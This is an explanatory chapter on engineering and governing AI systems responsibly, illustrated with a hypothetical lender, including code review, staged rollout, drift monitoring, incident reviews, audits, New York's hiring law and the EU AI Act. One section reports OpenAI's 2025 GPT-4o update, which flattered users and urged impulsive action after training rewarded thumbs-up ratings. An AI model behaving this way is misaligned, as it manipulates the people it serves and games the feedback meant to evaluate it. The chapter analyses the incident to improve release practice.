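The engineer submits the change as a pull request so that a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product. A colleague who knows the applicants might ask about people with short records, but one who checks only that the code runs will approve it. Prompts, cut-offs and test thresholds should go through the same review, since changing them can affect as many applicants as changing the code.

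*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked in June 2025 for twice as many completed pull requests per engineer. The company reached that target in April 2026. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Human reviewers looked at 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers covered 84%, up from 19%.

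The share of pull requests that undid (reverted) an earlier change did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem and traces it to that change. If the newcomers whom the lender refuses simply go elsewhere, nobody will revert the division by twelve. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The share can also fall while customers run into more faults. For example, if reverts rise from 20 in 1,000 changes to 30 in 2,000, the share drops from 2% to 1.5%. At this company, bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new code.

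This was one company with unlimited AI budgets. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with such traces was typically eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

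In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers also used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 13–23% let it write comments on its own. An AI reviewer might well catch the division by twelve, but if the same model wrote the code, it may make the same mistake again in review. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. The lender could let a new button colour skip it but should still require it for a new income calculation.

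### Trial, wider release and rollback

After review, the change has to pass the release gate, which includes the fairness test and, for the assistant, the evaluation suite. If the test data includes few recent immigrants, the income error could get through.

The lender can then run the new version on live applications while the old version still makes the decisions. Engineers read the cases where the two disagree. If many of the new refusals involve people with less than a year of records, the engineers can find the error before it harms anyone.

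A silent run can't show how applicants or loan officers respond to the new version, so the next step is to try it on a small share of users. The lender might randomly assign 5% of applicants to it and keep each person on the same version, so that nobody gets a different answer by applying again.

Suppose 5,000 people apply each week and a third belong to group B. The trial then includes about 83 members of group B a week. If the old version approves 34% of group B, the new version's approval rate after one week has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the team could easily miss a fall to 28%. Four weeks of data would halve the margin. A small trial exposes few people to a fault but gives the team little data about small groups, so the team should compare results again when it expands the trial to, say, 25% of applicants and then to everyone.

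Before the trial starts, the team should write down what would make it roll back, meaning return to the old version, and who can order this outside working hours. It also has to keep the old version ready to run, which may be impossible if a supplier has retired the language model that version used.

Rolling back the software does not reverse the decisions it made. The lender needs a record of which version handled each application so that it can find and reconsider those it wrongly refused.

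### Loosening oversight in stages

A team can reduce human oversight gradually as well. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health, a health-care company, prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the arrangement:

| Stage | Who gets prescriptions | What doctors do |
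|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 100 patients | Approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 patients | Review the system's decisions afterwards, every day |
| 3 | Later patients | Review a sample every week |

The system can choose only from preapproved skin treatments, and it does not handle severe acne. These limits make later review more reasonable, because a doctor who finds a mistake the next day can tell the patient to stop using a cream. With a stronger drug, a day's delay could be dangerous.

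Moving to the next stage should depend on results as well as on the number of patients. Utah set such conditions for another pilot, in which a company called Legion renews some psychiatric prescriptions. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, clinicians must agree with the system in more than 98% of the first 250 cases, and then in 99% of the next 1,000. The system can therefore pass the first stage with at most four disagreements, and a system with four could plausibly have a true disagreement rate as high as 4%.

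Agreement also depends on who reviews the recommendations. In the first five months of Utah's earliest renewal pilot, run by the company Doctronic, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that including cases that only a second doctor considered appropriate raised the figure to 97%. Some people thought the safeguards were insufficient, and in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board urged Utah to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*.

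Sampling often misses rare errors. If one prescription in 200 is seriously wrong and a doctor checks 20 a week, the doctor has about a 10% chance of seeing a seriously wrong one in any week. Patients therefore need an easy way to report problems, and someone has to read the reports.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI took most of these precautions in April 2025 and still released a ChatGPT update that it had to withdraw within days. The update made the GPT-4o model sycophantic, so it flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

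In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave much more detail. The company had combined several training changes that had each looked useful alone. One rewarded the model for replies that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

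Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. However, some of the company's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's written specification said models should not be sycophantic.

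OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than a few people's unease, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was also weaker evidence than it appeared. Thumbs-up ratings are among the results OpenAI looks at in such trials, and a model that has learned to win approval will tend to get good ratings. The lender would make the same mistake if it trained its assistant on satisfaction scores and then used those scores to decide whether to release it.

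OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. A slower release would have left more people on the old version that weekend, but it would also have produced fewer complaints to learn from.

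OpenAI then promised several changes to its process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

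The first change is probably the most important, because a test for sycophancy will not catch the next problem nobody has thought to measure. But a tester's unease can be a false alarm, so a practical rule would be to delay the release for a few days while someone looks for examples of the suspected problem. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which did not publish the size or length of its user trial, so outsiders can't judge how strong the favourable evidence was.

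### What to log

A team can investigate a failure only if it kept the right records. The lender might log these:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, prompt and code | Which applicants did a faulty version handle? |
| Inputs and retrieved documents | Was the data wrong, or did the model misuse it? |
| Score, cut-off and final decision | How often do loan officers override the model, and for whom? |
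| Blocked messages and actions taken | Does a guardrail stop one group more often? |
| Complaints and later payments | Was the decision right? |

These logs contain people's incomes and private messages, so the lender should restrict access to them, store any protected attributes separately, and delete everything after a set period.

The last row takes longest to fill in because some borrowers default two years after getting a loan. In the meantime, the team can use an earlier outcome, such as a missed payment in the first 60 days. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) gives a similar example from hospitals, which can count patients readmitted within 30 days when the outcome of interest takes 90. Once the later results arrive, the team has to check that the early measure predicted them equally well for each group. It might be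 less accurate for seasonal workers, who might miss a payment in February and catch up in June.

Some software estimates a model's performance from the model's own probabilities, before outcomes are known. If the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 0.90 probability of repaying, the software estimates 100 defaults, which would give the lender a profit of $400,000. If a recession then doubles the default rate among these borrowers, the estimate is still 100 defaults, but 200 borrowers default and the lender loses $200,000. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that such estimates are typically too optimistic when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

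### Measuring drift

Lenders often look for drift with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the distribution of applicants now with the distribution when the team tested the model. Engineers sort applicants into bins, for example by score, and calculate

PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) ln(*q* / *p*)

where *p* is a bin's old share of applicants and *q* is its new share. Suppose half of the applicants used to score above 0.80 and half below, and the split is now 60/40. Then

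PSI = 0.10 × ln(0.60 / 0.50) + (−0.10) × ln(0.40 / 0.50) ≈ 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports criticism that the rule does not account for the number of people or bins. With ten bins and 100 new applicants, the index averages about 0.09 even if nothing has changed. With 100,000 applicants, a value of 0.04 is certainly not due to chance. The index also becomes infinite if a bin has people in one period and none in the other.

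A model's performance can fall while its PSI stays low, because the PSI compares who applies, or what scores they get, and contains no information about who repays. In the recession example, applicants' scores could stay the same, giving a PSI of zero, while defaults doubled. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a case in which the share of a model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor that worked without outcomes gave a reliable signal. A check that used real outcomes detected the fall soon after it began if the outcomes arrived immediately, but never detected it during the simulation if they took months or years to arrive.

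The overall PSI can also stay low when one group's scores change a lot. Suppose group B makes up a tenth of applicants, and the share of its members who score above 0.80 falls from 50% to 20%, while everyone else's scores stay the same. The PSI is 0.004 for all applicants but 0.42 for group B alone. The lender should therefore calculate the PSI for each group that is large enough, along with approval rates and complaints.

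High drift values can be false alarms. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every drift test was highly statistically significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. An advertising campaign that brings in younger applicants will raise the lender's PSI, even though the model may handle them well. Drift is a reason to look at recent cases, and perhaps to collect outcomes sooner, before deciding whether to retrain.

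### Epic's sepsis alert

Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, before outsiders had adequately tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the alert on records of 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

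The alert missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%. It still flagged 18% of all stays, and only about one flag in eight was correct. The researchers also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

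Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing records and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted, since an alert that only confirms a doctor's suspicion adds little.

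Michigan's result did not apply everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the model's first version found AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The old version ran silently in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better in every health system, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. The researchers found no large differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated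 with how common sepsis was in each group.

The newer version of the sepsis alert still produced many false alarms. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, only 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That cut-off was a score of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more patients than it expected. The study was not designed to test whether the alert saved lives. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

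Alerts can look less accurate when staff act on them and prevent the outcomes they predicted. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged patients would have needed intensive care, but early treatment keeps 20 of them out. Only 20 of the 100 alerts then appear correct in the records, and a hospital might switch off a system that was helping. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes estimating how many bad outcomes the treatment prevented and adding them to the recorded total. This worked well in the paper's simulations, but it requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect. Hiding the alert for randomly chosen patients would measure its accuracy more directly, but would put those patients at some risk.

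Hospitals should decide in advance which monitoring results would make them act. An example plan in *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, has staff check the model and its AUC by group every quarter. They must validate the model again if the AUC falls below 0.72 or the condition's prevalence changes by more than 10%. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of health-care AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

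### Incident reports and blameless reviews

Suppose the lender's assistant quoted last year's late fee to 1,400 applicants over nine days. The team first has to stop the harm by removing the old fee schedule or switching off answers about fees. It then has to tell the affected applicants and correct what they were charged. An incident report records when the problem began, who noticed it, which applicants it affected, what the team did and what it will change.

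Many software teams follow this with a blameless review. Participants assume that their colleagues acted reasonably given what they knew, and ask why the mistake was easy to make. They might ask why the system accepted an expired document, and why a complaint on the second day didn't reach an engineer until the ninth. The team learns more from these questions than from concluding that someone uploaded the wrong file, which leads only to a warning to be careful. It might then add expiry dates to documents, send fee complaints straight to the team, and store the failed conversation as a new test. Each change needs an owner and a deadline so that it gets made.

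The reason for leaving out blame is that engineers who expect punishment will report fewer mistakes, and near misses are especially easy to keep quiet about. Managers still have to deal with someone who hides a known danger. OpenAI's second account of the ChatGPT failure is a public example of this approach. It describes a wrong decision and the reasons for it without naming who made it. The programmer Simon Willison had found the first account thin, but he compared the second to a good review of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

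Public databases collect incidents from many companies, often from news reports. Before release, a team analysing hazards can read them to learn about failures it would not have imagined, and one well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen.

Incident databases can't show how often AI systems fail. If a database has 30 reports about one chatbot and three about another, but the first has 100 times as many users, the second has ten times as many reports per user. Reports may also rise because more people use AI or because journalists have become more interested in it. Reports about medical devices have similar problems. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a review of methods for assessing these devices, lists underreporting, incomplete information, missing user numbers and late warnings among the weaknesses of such data.

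Some kinds of failure are also more likely to go unreported than others. A chatbot that insults a customer may reach the news the same day, because the customer can take a screenshot. The newcomers whom the lender refused because of a division by twelve would probably never appear in a database, because they received only an ordinary refusal.

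## How managers, outside auditors and the law affect what teams do

Suppose that a week before release, an engineer at the lender notices that the new income calculation divides eight months of pay by twelve. She could correct the code in an hour, but rerunning all the tests would delay the release. Whether she reports the fault may depend on how her manager treated the last person who delayed a release.

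Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that companies give responsible AI work a low priority. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes what this is like for engineers. Alessia Vlasceanu, a computer scientist there, led an interview study of engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The researchers say these engineers have "ethical awareness without ethical agency" because they readily identified problems such as unfair automated decisions, and described safeguards they wanted to build but couldn't.

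The university's announcement does not give the number of interviews, and engineers who agree to discuss ethics with a researcher may care about it more than their colleagues do. Vlasceanu also thinks that training individual engineers harder won't be the deciding factor. That may go too far, because training could help engineers who notice a risk but don't know how to measure or remove it. But it won't help much if their managers refuse them the time to use it.

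### Deadlines, promotions and speaking up

Practitioners often have to fit fairness and privacy checks into a schedule and budget set by another team. In studies from 2024 and 2025, some told interviewers they only had time for superficial tests. At the lender, the fairness test might be inconclusive because group B has too few reliable applicants, and collecting more data might take two months. If the sales team has promised a partner a launch in two weeks, the manager can see in the budget what a delay would cost, but not the applicants whom the model would wrongly refuse.

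Deng and colleagues report that companies tend to assign engineers to building models first, leaving few to test them for bias. The problem is worse at start-ups. In a 2021 study by Crockett and colleagues, people at small companies agreed that checking for bias was important, but they were struggling to stay in business and could do little of it.

Promotion criteria can discourage an engineer from raising a concern even when raising it would benefit the company. Suppose one in four suspected faults is real, checking one costs a lender $40,000 in delay, and a real fault would cost it $400,000. Each check then saves the lender $60,000 on average (a quarter of $400,000, minus $40,000). But three times out of four, the engineer who asked for the check has delayed a release for nothing, and her manager may remember that at her next review. Even when she is right, nobody sees the harm she prevented,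 so a colleague who launched two features in the same period has more to show.

Vlasceanu's interviewees worked in organisations where, as she puts it, "raising concerns costs you professionally". The 2026 review gives other reasons to avoid this work. Practitioners in several studies said that colleagues had chosen projects with more resources, and those who stayed often took on duties beyond their jobs and burned out. Specialist posts, where they exist, are often insecure, a finding for which the review cites Rakova and colleagues (2021), among others.

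Leaving a company removes some of the risk of speaking up. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon told New York's City Council in October 2026, a month after resigning from Anthropic, that the industry's approach was "extremely reckless". But a former employee can no longer fix the code, so the lender would do better to give its engineers credit for well-founded concerns, even if they turn out to be mistaken.

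### Unclear ownership

Sometimes nobody has the job of fixing a problem. The lender's web team runs the upload page that rejects some payslips, while its modelling team counts only completed applications. Both teams can meet their targets while people in group B give up and go uncounted.

*Excuses, Excuses*, a paper on the professional identity of AI developers, discusses the "problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to a result that each has an excuse. It draws on earlier studies to argue that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role but lack a community that could examine their choices.

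It is even harder to tell who is responsible when several companies build one product. The supplier of the lender's language model may never see the applicants' conversations, and the lender can't see how the supplier trained the model. Cobbe and colleagues (2023), whose interviews the 2026 review describes, call the limit of what each company can see an "accountability horizon". To check its model for bias, the supplier may need sensitive data that only the lender holds.

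The lender could deal with part of this in its contract by asking for notice before the supplier changes the model, a named person to receive reports of bias, and a deadline for replies. If a small lender lacks the bargaining power to get these terms, it should at least decide who on its own staff will follow up with the supplier.

### Specialists, reviews and customer demand

Managers could reply that much of this is out of date. Companies have created specialist posts, and some now require reviews before they buy or release an AI system. Deng and colleagues cite recent studies of companies that replaced voluntary guidelines with compulsory checklists and internal audits. Others set up committees that bring together several departments. In several studies, managers judged some practitioners partly on how well they documented their work, which directly addresses the problem with promotions.

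Studies from 2024 and 2025 found that customers also helped, because work on explaining models' decisions gained support inside companies once customers visibly wanted it. A bank that licenses the lender's model could insist on clear reasons for each refusal and cancel its contract if it didn't get them. A refused applicant has no such contract, so customer demand may do less for the people most at risk.

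A company can appoint someone or set up a committee without changing any of its products. According to the review, boards that examine algorithms are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority or resources. Studies in finance, hiring and health care found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

The specialist jobs may also be changing. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig tracked jobs in what she calls the responsible tech workforce. Ethics-focused positions, including algorithmic auditors, fell from 58% of these jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical roles focused on compliance grew rapidly. The percentages alone don't establish her conclusion that the field has largely evaporated, because the share would fall this far with no jobs lost if the total had grown about sevenfold.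 Compliance engineers may also run the same fairness tests that auditors did. But because their job is to meet legal requirements, they have less reason to look for harms that the law does not mention.

The lender could check whether its reviews matter by counting how many of its last 20 releases they delayed, changed or stopped. If the count is zero, the reviewers probably have no real power or see the product too late to change it.

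### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Outsiders can put pressure on a company by testing its product and publishing the results. The best-known example is Gender Shades, an audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photo of their face. It published error rates by sex and skin type for products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three companies' systems in August 2018, using the same photographs. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, more than for any other group, and overall error rates had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 points.

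The researchers also tested two companies that the first audit had not named:

| Company | Overall error rate | Error rate for darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.66% | 31.37% |
| Kairos | 6.60% | 22.50% |

Both did much worse than the named companies. Amazon's product misclassified almost a third of darker-skinned women, but it would have passed a release gate that required only an overall error rate below 10%.

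Amazon and Kairos are a weak control group for judging whether publicity caused the improvement, because the first audit did not test them and nobody knows how much they had changed. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% a year earlier, Amazon would have improved by about as much as some of the named companies did.

The auditors also did not choose the companies they named at random, and five companies are too few to average out differences in staff, customers and release schedules. The named companies might have been about to release better versions anyway. The larger improvement for darker-skinned women than for other groups does not prove that the companies were responding to the audit, because an upgrade that halved every group's errors would cut a 30% error rate by 15 percentage points but a 2% rate by only one.

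All three companies named in the audit updated their products within months and reduced the disparities it had exposed, and publicity probably contributed. To measure the effect of publicity properly, researchers could test 20 products, publish the results for a random half, and retest all of them six months later. They would have to keep quiet about known faults in the other half until then, which might be hard to justify.

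The same approach would be hard to use on the lender. Anyone could pay to send photographs to the facial analysis products, just as researchers could buy advertisements to test Meta's delivery system. Outsiders can't send the lender thousands of invented loan applications, and they don't know which refused applicants would have repaid. Improving the face software also gave the companies a better product to sell, whereas the lender might lose money by closing its gap.

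### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires companies to publish test results for hiring software instead of leaving researchers to obtain them. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and examines the results.

An employer or employment agency may use an automated tool to help choose people for jobs or promotions only if it has done three things:

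- An independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year.
- The employer has posted a summary of the audit on its website.
- The employer has notified the candidates or employees.

The audit must report a selection rate and an impact ratio (each group's rate divided by the highest group's) by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

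For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a disparity at the employer's actual cut-off. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 200 applicants with the highest scores, and 150 of them come from the first group, the impact ratio for interviews is 50/150, or 0.33.

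### How few audits researchers found

Six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits (one report can cover several tools or jobs). They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

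The difference between 2% and 98% doesn't measure how many companies broke the law, because some tracking software does not score anyone, some companies may not hire in New York, and the researchers had no central register to search. The law also covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the city's rules count a tool this way if the employer relies only on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion.

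Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fit that description. Suppose a company's software ranks 2,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50 files. The company might say the recruiter makes the decision, even though the software has in effect rejected 1,950 people. The journalist Hilke Schellmann says many employers use this loophole, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

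Because employers have so much freedom, an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the company is breaking the law or is exempt. Wright and colleagues, who had searched earlier, called this "null compliance". An employer may also have a reason to decide it is exempt, since a published ratio of 0.6 could interest a lawyer representing rejected applicants.

### What the published audits left out

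Readers may learn little about an employer from the audit it posts. Auditors may combine data from several companies that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to have posted results from the same analyses, and readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from each employer. If one employer sets a much higher cut-off than the others, combined data can hide the effect on its applicants.

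When there isn't enough real data, the law permits "test data", which 16% of the reports used. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random. With enough invented applicants, random scores will give every group nearly the same rate, regardless of how the tool treats real applicants.

Missing information about race and sex was a more common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. If *x* applicants did not state their race, one can calculate the lowest and highest possible selection rates for a group by assuming that all of them belonged to it:

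selected / (applicants + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applicants + *x*)

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the impact ratio is 0.90. If another 50 applicants did not state their race, the true rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 45/150 to 95/150, which gives a ratio between 0.60 and 1.27.

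Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits. Under its deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, the four-fifths benchmark. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Employers published some unflattering results. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always in a comparison by race or by race and sex combined. Applicants and regulators can ask about such results. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the analysis.

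### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In September 2024, more than a year after the law took effect, the department told Columbia News Service that it had received no complaints. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying, because applicants who receive an ordinary rejection often don't know that software played a part. Those who did want to complain might not have got through. DLA Piper reports that in a New York State Comptroller review published in December 2025, 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's telephone hotline never reached the department.

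The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had identified one problem in 32 companies' audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, and interview companies or ask for demonstrations where appropriate. Demonstrations could help with the loophole because an official who watches a recruiter work can see whether anyone opens the files the software ranked low.

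Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money and staff and a new data analysis division. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The department's commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In autumn 2026 he set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief. These are signs of intent, but the number of employers that publish audits over the next year or two will be a better measure of enforcement.

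### What the EU AI Act asks of engineers

The European Union's AI Act covers much more of the engineering work. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it applies to companies that put AI systems on the EU market or into service there, wherever the companies are based. An American lender that used its model on applicants in France would therefore have to comply.

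The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or help choose whom to hire. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed under its own name, and fewer fall on the deployer, the company that uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own model is both a provider and a deployer.

This is roughly what the Act's main technical requirements would mean for the repayment model:

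| Requirement | What the lender's team might do |
|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the system's life | Reopen the hazard analysis after complaints from seasonal workers |
| Examine the data for likely bias and address it | Correct the labels that recorded group B's late payers as defaulters too early |
| Write technical documentation before release | Record how the team chose the target, the data and the cut-off |
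| Keep automatic logs | Store which version scored each application |
| Give deployers usable instructions | Warn other banks not to set interest rates with the score |
| Allow effective human oversight | Show loan officers the income history and let them override a refusal |
| Be suitably accurate, robust and secure | Test applicants with only eight months of records |

The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures and assigned responsibilities for this work. It must check that the AI system conforms to the Act before release and monitor it afterwards. For a credit model, the provider can do the conformity check itself.

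The Act's requirements are closer to good engineering practice than New York's single ratio is, but they contain few numbers. They don't set a maximum gap in wrongful refusals, so the head of lending would still have to decide whether a two-point gap is acceptable. European standards bodies are late in writing the technical standards that will explain how companies can comply.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

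The late standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also cites delays in setting up the national bodies that will oversee it. The new dates come from National Law Review and the law firm VdA. For an engineering team, the main points as of December 5, 2026 are these:

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
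| Providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI | In force, in a softer form than before |
| Providers must mark AI-generated content so that it can be detected | In force since December 2, 2026 |
| Companies may, under strict conditions, use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias | In force |
| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as credit and hiring models | From December 2, 2027 (previously August 2, 2026) |
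| High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | From August 2, 2028 |

The lender's team therefore does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements for its repayment model. If the lender received 5,000 applications a week from EU residents, it would decide on about 350,000 during the 16-month delay. Other laws, including those on data protection and discrimination, still apply to those decisions.

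The amended EU AI Act's permission to use sensitive data could matter sooner to teams whose datasets don't record race. It lets providers and deployers process such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, whereas it previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this change among those now in force.

Under the safeguards, a company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or when the normal retention period ends, whichever comes first. But a fairness test that runs on every new version needs those data each time. The lender should ask a lawyer whether bias in a model that it keeps retraining ever counts as corrected, before an engineer builds the test around a permanent table of the data.

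### Paperwork and real change

A company can satisfy a law on paper without changing its product. Deng and colleagues compare AI rules with earlier American laws against job discrimination. According to Edelman's research, companies responded to those laws by expanding human resources departments and adding formal procedures, which could have little to do with how they actually treated people. Courts sometimes accepted such procedures as evidence of good faith. Vlasceanu reports something similar among AI engineers and calls it "compliance theatre".

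The EU's approach carries this risk because it requires many documents and lets some providers assess themselves. The July amendment reduces some of the paperwork. Small and medium-sized companies, not just the very smallest, can now use a simplified quality management system, and registration is simpler for some systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules. A small lender's applicants could benefit from these changes if the old forms mostly took time away from testing.

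The EU handles exemptions better than New York does. Some systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring are exempt from the EU's high-risk rules because they pose no significant risk. The provider of such a system must write down its assessment before release and enter the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask for the assessment. In New York, an employer can decide that its tool falls outside the law without telling anyone. But New York's summaries contain numbers that any rejected applicant can read, while most of the EU's technical documentation is for regulators.

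Inspectors in either place could learn more by asking about decisions than by checking documents. They might ask the lender what the last three faults its team found were, what it did about each, and who accepted any that it left unfixed. They could then check the answers by running the model on a few test applications. This takes more skill than confirming that a file exists, and the Comptroller's findings in New York suggest that agencies don't always manage even the simpler task.

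A law can still help engineers before anyone enforces it. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners often won support from managers by pointing to legal risk, and some companies wrote policies and hired specialists because they expected regulation. The engineer who found the division by twelve could argue that the lender will soon have to show that its model copes with incomplete records, though her manager can answer that the rule does not apply until December 2027.

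## Whether these practices reduce harm

An engineer who asks her manager for two weeks to run fairness tests should be able to say what the tests are likely to achieve. The evidence she could offer comes in four levels:

| Level | Question | What success would mean at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Can practitioners use the tool? | Engineers run a toolkit on the repayment model without help |
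| Practice | Does it change what they do? | They compare error rates by group before every release |
| Metric | Does the model improve on some measure? | The gap in wrongful refusals falls from ten points to two |
| Harm | Are fewer people harmed? | More reliable applicants get loans, and no more borrowers sink into debt |

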